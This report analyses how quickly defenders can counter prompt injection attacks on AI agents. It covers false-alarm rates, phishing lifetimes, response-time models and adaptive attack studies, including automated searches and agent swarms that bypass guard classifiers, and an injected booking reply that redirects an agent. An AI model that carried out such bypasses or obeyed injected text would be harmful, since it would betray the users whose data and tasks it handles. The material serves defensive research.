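Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, tried to automate the whole process of turning a missed attack into a new defense. Their program runs beside an agent and checks its incoming text with rules, then with a language model if no rule matches. When an attack gets through, another language model writes a new rule or detection prompt. The program tests the draft on known attacks and harmless tasks, and installs it if it passes. On the researchers' own collection of new injection techniques, the added defenses substantially reduced attack success in three agent environments.

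The rules were fast but missed most attacks. On AgentDojo, a test that places injections in data that the agent's tools return, the starting rules caught 3.2% of attacks and the full system caught all of them. On three other test sets, the rules caught 5% to 48% and the full system 82% to 89%. The rules took about a hundredth of a second per check and raised no false alarms, while the full system took about five seconds and flagged 3.2% of harmless texts.

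An attacker could exploit automatic updates by sending a stream of new injections, making the defender pay for thousands of attempts to write rules. To limit this, CAITLYN by default waits 60 minutes between attempts and makes at most ten a day. It shares new defenses with other installations only if the user agrees and human experts have reviewed them. So one computer might have a new rule within the hour, while other users wait for the review.

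### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's assistant reads a million documents a day and ten of them contain an injection, which is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. A guard classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate documents raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all ten attacks, about 99% of its alarms are false. Stripe's fraud model has the same error rate, but a much smaller share of its alarms are false because fraud is a hundred times more common than the injections in this example.

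The table shows the effect of other error rates. The last column uses the statistical rule that if a detector raises no false alarms on *n* legitimate documents, testers can be about 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below 3/*n*.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real if all ten attacks are caught | Legitimate documents, all correctly passed, needed to confirm the rate |
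|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 300,000 |

Published detectors are far from the bottom row. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that 89.3% of one detector's alarms were correct when one input in ten was an injection, but only 7.0% were when one in 1,000 was. With the same error rates, ten injections per million inputs would mean about 1,300 false alarms for each real one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, because a system that checks everything its tools return sees mostly harmless text. Even at that rate, a system checking a million documents a day would raise about 10,000 false alarms daily.

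The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless material being checked. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. A company whose staff often discuss security would therefore get more false alarms than the average rate suggests.

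A detector won't catch all ten attacks either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined two detectors that companies use in production and found that they missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that succeeded. The attacks they missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the detectors weren't better at catching the more dangerous ones.

A false positive rate of 0.1% can be acceptable where there is less to check and attacks are more common. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a program that looks for malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python code. At that rate, it raised about two false alarms a day and found between two and three malicious packages. One person can check these alerts in a few minutes.

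### Why testing takes longer than the fix

A developer has to know a new classifier's false positive rate before letting it block anything, and low rates take a lot of data to measure. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the defenses from their email contest on 1,000 real messages from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. Three defenses wrongly flagged between 4.0% and 5.7% of the messages. A text classifier flagged none, but a test of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of almost 0.3%. On a million documents a day, that rate would produce almost 3,000 false alarms.

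Shadow deployment provides much more data, because every document the assistant reads becomes a test case. A service that handles a million documents a day processes 300,000 in about seven hours, while one that handles 10,000 a day needs a month. A longer test may be better even for the larger service, since seven hours overnight might include few of the invoices and meeting notes that arrive in the morning.

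Somebody also has to decide which alarms are false, and at two minutes each, 1,000 alarms take 33 hours to review. Swanda and colleagues point out that labeling errors in harmless data must be rarer than the false positives the developer is trying to measure. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless document in 200 as an attack, they can't confirm that a classifier makes that mistake only once in 1,000.

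A narrow signature avoids most of this work. The developer can run it on stored documents, look at the few that match, and release it the same day if they are all attacks. The classifier update can follow once there is enough test data. But even a signature can wrongly flag next week's legitimate mail if the stored documents contain nothing like it.

The developer can also release a new classifier sooner if its false alarms do less harm. Operator's monitor, for example, paused the task and warned the user instead of permanently blocking the page. Fawcett's reasoning about spam applies here in reverse, because a missed injection is worse than a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, stopping ten attacks is worth ten times as much as avoiding 1,000 pauses.

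But users get tired of pauses. Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. If errors were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. The errors probably cluster on certain sites, so some users would see many pauses and others none. People who see a false warning in about one task in seven may start to dismiss warnings, including those about real attacks.

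## How much protection a faster response buys

The value of a quick fix depends on how long attackers would have kept using the attack without the fix, and on how soon they find a way around it. Retraining a guard classifier in a day doesn't help if attackers have already stopped using the attack.

### A model of response time

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts a day for *T* days, and the defender's response time is *L* days. A share *s*<sub>0</sub> of the attempts succeeds before the fix reaches users, and a smaller share *s*<sub>1</sub> succeeds afterwards. The number of successful attacks is

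harm = *N* × [*s*<sub>0</sub> × min(*L*, *T*) + *s*<sub>1</sub> × max(*T* − *L*, 0)]

The first part counts successes up to the fix or the end of the attack, whichever comes first. The second part counts successes after the fix.

If attackers make 10,000 attempts a day for ten days, and a fix cuts their success rate from 20% to 1%, they succeed 2,900 times when the defender responds in one day, with 2,000 of those successes on the first day. They succeed 20,000 times if the response takes ten days or more. Even an instant fix would leave 1,000 successes. Each day cut from a response time of ten days or less prevents 1,900 successes, but cutting it from 60 days to 30 would prevent none because the attack ends after ten.

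The share of the harm that a fix prevents, compared with no fix at all, is

(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>0</sub>) × (1 − *L*/*T*)

when *L* is smaller than *T*, and zero otherwise. The table applies this formula to three assumed lifetimes, with the same assumed success rates. The response times are also assumptions. They range from a hand-written rule to a new release of the main model.

| Response time | Attack lasts 21 hours | Attack lasts 10 days | Attack lasts 180 days |
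|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 89% | 95% |
| 4 days | 0% | 57% | 93% |
| 60 days | 0% | 0% | 63% |

A one-hour response prevents most of the harm from the 21-hour attack, while a 16-hour response prevents little of it. Against the 180-day attack, the two work almost equally well, and a developer that waits two months for its next model still prevents more than half of the harm. A faster response doesn't help against an attack that somebody uses only once, because the attempt is over before defenders can make a fix.

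### How long attacks last

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how long phishing attacks last, working with a large financial company that phishers often impersonate. Many fake pages load the company's logo or other files from its real servers, so the company's logs recorded 4.8 million victims visiting such pages over a year.

On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. Anti-phishing organizations detected an attack almost nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect. By the time of detection, 62.73% of victims had visited. If victims had arrived at a steady rate, as the model assumes, the figure would have been about 41%. Large campaigns do much of their damage early, so the first hours matter more than the table shows, and a late fix prevents less.

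The fix also took effect gradually. Phishing pages were still 72% as effective as before one hour after detection, and 44% as effective after two hours. From about the seventh hour, the figure stayed below 10%.

A second study, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), instead measured how long phishing sites stayed online after they were reported. It took 286,237 addresses from an industry exchange and checked each site every 30 minutes. The median site lasted 5.46 hours, but the mean was 54 hours because a minority survived for weeks. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, included 18.4% of the addresses, after an average of 4.5 days. Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only attacks on PayPal, and only pages that loaded files from PayPal's servers.

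A third measure of delay starts when the attacker registers a domain. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a malicious domain and its detection by a blocklist, for domains that were maliciously registered. Attackers may have left the domains unused for much of that time, so the figure probably overstates the delay from first use.

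| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oest and colleagues, single attacks | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | 21 hours (mean) |
| Oest and colleagues, attacks grouped by domain | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | 13.55 days (mean) |
| Lee and colleagues | Report to an industry exchange | Site goes offline | 5.46 hours (median), 54 hours (mean) |
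| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Domain registration | Detection by a blocklist | 16.3 days (median) |

The averages don't show how unevenly victims were distributed across attacks. Oest and colleagues found that the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of the victims. The biggest campaign ran for 259 days on one hacked website, while another of the top 20 drew almost 50,000 visits in a single day. A four-day response would have prevented most of the harm from the first but none from the second.

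All of these lifetimes depend on how quickly defenders respond. Phishing sites often disappear because somebody takes them down, and attackers would probably keep each site running longer if defenders were slower, so a median lifetime of five hours doesn't show that a response in six hours is pointless. Some sites last because the attackers keep changing them. Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those that hardly changed, although a site that survives longer also has more time to change.

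Injections may last longer than phishing pages. A phishing email does its harm when a person reads it, usually soon after it arrives, while an email with an injection can sit in a mailbox until an agent opens it. An assistant that summarizes two years of correspondence with a supplier could read an injection from the first month. Khodayari and colleagues traced the history of pages with injections and found that most had contained one a year earlier. Many of these were harmless, but if criminals leave the same text in place for months, even slow model hardening has time to help.

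### Waiting for enough reports

The response time includes the time it takes to notice the attack. If a defender relies on reports from users and needs a certain number of examples,

noticing time = examples needed / (attacks delivered per hour or day × share reported)

Sangfor's guard classifier needs at least 30 examples for an update. If a spam filter needed the same number, and recipients reported 0.5% of 100,000 spam messages an hour, the defender would have enough reports after 3.6 minutes. If attackers delivered 20 prompt injections a day and users reported 1% of them, collecting 30 would take 150 days. These rates are invented, but in the second case nearly all the delay would come from collecting examples, and halving a 16-hour update would save eight hours out of five months.

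In the example, the defender against injections waits 60,000 times longer than the spam filter's owner but lets through fewer attacks. The spammers deliver 6,000 messages before the 30th report, and the injection attackers deliver 3,000. These totals depend only on how many examples the defender needs and what share of attacks is reported. If attackers send faster, the wait is shorter, but the same number of attacks gets through before it ends.

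The defender can shorten the wait by using a guard that needs fewer examples. A guard that can learn from one example, as in the jailbreak experiments by Peng and colleagues, would be ready to train after five days and 100 injections. The defender can also find the attack in its own tests before anybody uses it, which cuts the noticing time to zero. But if it relies only on user reports and needs 30 of them, an attacker who sends fewer than 3,000 injections will usually finish before the defender can respond.

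### Mass and targeted attacks

Oest and colleagues distinguish large-scale phishing, which profits from volume, from spearphishing, which targets particular people or groups. Mass attackers need volume because most recipients ignore their messages. In earlier research that Oest and colleagues cite, only 5% to 8% of recipients clicked on the link. That volume also gives defenders the reports and near-identical copies they learn from.

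A fast response can therefore make a mass attack unprofitable. In the ten-day example, if the attack costs $1,500 to develop and each success earns $1, attackers facing a one-day response take in $2,900 and make a profit. With a one-hour response they take in about $1,080 and lose money, so they may not attack at all. The harm formula leaves out this benefit because it takes the number of attempts as given. The benefit depends on new attacks being expensive to develop, but when Google's researchers tested an undefended Gemini 2.0, a successful injection cost less than $10 to find.

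A targeted attacker might send five emails to the finance staff of one company, hoping that an AI assistant will forward a contract. If the contract is worth $50,000, one success pays for a lot of preparation. With 1% of injections reported, the expected number of reports is 0.05, so a faster update wouldn't protect this company. It depends on defenses that already work on the first attempt.

The work of preparing a targeted attack has protected most people, since the attacker has to find out who handles the contracts and write a convincing message. Language models can do some of this work cheaply. An attacker could have a program write a differently worded injection for each of 10,000 recipients, and a signature would then match very few of them. The defender could still respond if its guard learned to recognize the technique, so the tests on modified attacks matter more here than the tests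 on copies.

### When attackers find a way around the fix

The harm formula treats the fix as permanent, but attackers can change the attack until it works again. Let *A* be the bypass time. If the defender needs time *L* to respond to each new variant, and the attacker then needs time *A* to find the next one, the share of time during which some variant works is

*L* / (*L* + *A*)

Assuming the defender takes 20 hours to respond and the attacker takes one hour to find a bypass, attacks work 95% of the time. If the defender responds in one hour, they still work half the time. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so making a bypass take twice as long to find helps as much as responding twice as fast. To keep attacks working less than 5% of the time, the defender has to respond at least 19 times faster than the attacker finds a bypass, or within about three minutes if a bypass takes an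 hour.

In one Instagram phishing campaign that Lee and colleagues observed, the attackers changed the address behind their links nine times within 24 hours, far faster than a blocklist that takes days to add an address can respond. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) reports that some phishing emails seemed to return after about five weeks in slightly different form, perhaps to get past updated spam filters.

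*The Attacker Moves Second* offers the best-known evidence on how quickly attackers can bypass language model defenses. In October 2025 its 14 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The defenses used four approaches: wording added to the prompt, training on known attacks, separate detectors, and information hidden from the attacker. The original evaluations found attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

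The earlier evaluations used fixed lists of attacks or general search programs that weren't adapted to the defense. In each round of the new attacks, the attacker proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the revisions and a second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The search used up to 800 queries per case on 80 tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows results for an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where the defense is itself a trained model.

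| Defense | How it works | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Guard classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | Guard classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |
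| MetaSecAlign | Model trained against injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Assuming each query takes a minute, these medians correspond to bypass times of about 15 to 45 minutes. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defense, with medians of 38 to 110 queries. All the medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the typical bypass time.

People did better than the search program. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both they and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so the perfect collective result came from many people with different ideas.

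These tests gave attackers more information than most criminals would have. The search program received the agent's output after each attempt and, when it attacked a detector, the detector's confidence score. Somebody who emails a stranger's assistant may see no reply, but they can practice on their own account if the victim uses a widely available product. If developers limited each account to ten tests a day, an attacker with one account would need almost five days to make the 46 queries for PIGuard, and with a 20-hour response attacks would work about 15% of the time instead of 95%. The attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

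*The Attacker Moves Second* also tested each defense without letting the defender respond. It measures how quickly attackers can find a bypass but doesn't show what a defender who keeps updating could achieve. The paper acknowledges that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks.

### Later tests of the same claim

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment on two small models. On a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the most successful fixed attack against each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a model from Meta's Llama family, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The effect is therefore real but smaller than in the original study. It may also be overstated, because the paper tested adaptive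 attacks on only 40 cases, chosen as vulnerable, and fixed attacks on 420.

The researchers then built their own defense, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The usual defenses check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can change how it looks. During training, the attacking model earned extra reward for strategies that previous attacks hadn't used. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded in less than 10% of cases against the trained models, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. The researchers were testing their own defense, and if they used 40 cases again, 10% is only four successes. The result still suggests that training on varied attacks can make bypasses much harder to find.

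*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reported bleaker results for defenses inside the model. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups over hundreds of rounds, and every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave away all their embedded secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defense that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If attackers never find a bypass, one fix is enough, even if it comes slowly. But code can look for a known password far more easily than it can decide whether an assistant should send a particular email.

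### Whether the loop gets ahead

OpenAI says it is finding new attack strategies before criminals use them, and that each cycle of discovery and training should make attacks harder and more expensive. It also says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it claims only that the risk can keep falling. In the model's terms, a developer that finds an attack first has a response time of zero, and the ten-day example ends with 1,000 successes instead of 2,900 or 20,000. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, a safety "flywheel" because each version helps to harden the next model. They acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages and on some kinds of jailbreak.

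Google DeepMind's newest test gives some evidence on whether defenders are gaining. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini models against an attacker made of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts, and together could make 320 queries per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make the target do something unrelated to the user's request but not obviously harmful. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and text in the booking system's reply makes the agent enter blood pressure readings in a health app. The researchers chose such goals so that a model couldn't pass merely by recognizing a dangerous action. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the first 150 queries.

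| Defender | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Argon resists any one attacker far more often than 3.6 Flash does, which supports OpenAI's claim that attacks become more expensive. Argon is also by far the strongest attacker against any one defender. When each model faces an attacker of its own generation, the resistance rates are 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%, so Google's defenders have roughly kept pace with its attackers since 3.7 Flash. Argon is larger than the Flash models, however, so the series doesn't isolate the effect of hardening. When Argon attacked itself with the full 320 queries, it resisted in only 66% of scenarios.

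Criminals might not have an attacker this strong, because Kurakin and colleagues ran the Gemini models without their safety classifiers, which outsiders normally can't switch off. When they used openly available models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as attackers, Argon resisted 150 queries in more than 96% of scenarios. The same open models were very weak defenders, and with the full budget Argon's attacks succeeded against each in 99% of scenarios. Google's additional safeguards around the model were also off in the main test, so the figures probably understate how well its products are protected.

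Attackers can also learn from their successes. In one version of the test, the attacking agents started with no known strategies and saved each successful one to a shared collection for later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the first 150 queries from Argon in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the collection stayed empty. The formula for repeated bypass treats the attacker's bypass time, *A*, as fixed, but here it shrinks with every success, so a defender whose response time stays the same would gradually become less protected.

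### Harm that a later fix cannot undo

The model doesn't account for the fact that some successful attacks do more harm than others, or that an update can't undo them. If an agent forwards somebody's tax documents to an attacker, an example OpenAI uses, the attacker keeps them however soon the fix comes. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* describes the same problem with fake websites. By the time defenders removed a site, many people had already entered their details and the attackers were moving on to new sites.

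A fast response can still limit the harm from some leaks. Oest and colleagues found that 7.42% of the known customers who visited a phishing page later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after the visit, though the fastest thieves needed less than an hour. A company that identifies the victims within a day can therefore reset many passwords before thieves use them, and the financial company used the study's data to protect accounts this way. Similarly, a developer that finds a successful injection in its records could warn users to replace stolen keys, which may help them more than the next model would. This remedy doesn't work for leaked medical records or confidential contracts, because they can't be replaced.

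A persistent attacker also needs to succeed only once against a valuable target. If a fix lowers the success rate to 1% and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At a success rate of 0.1%, it is still almost 10%. OpenAI's argument is about the total risk across all its users, and the loop can lower that total while leaving one company exposed.

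Stolen data can't be taken back, so developers need safeguards that work on the first attempt. OpenAI advises people to use Atlas without logging in to websites where the task allows it, which leaves an injected agent with less to steal. Asking users to confirm before the agent sends anything can also stop a theft on the first attempt. If users refused 80% of the harmful actions in the ten-day example, attackers would succeed 4,000 times without a fix, compared with 2,900 times with a one-day fix and no confirmations. With both, they would succeed 580 times. Confirmations would also protect people attacked on the first day, before the fix, to the extent that they read what they were confirming.
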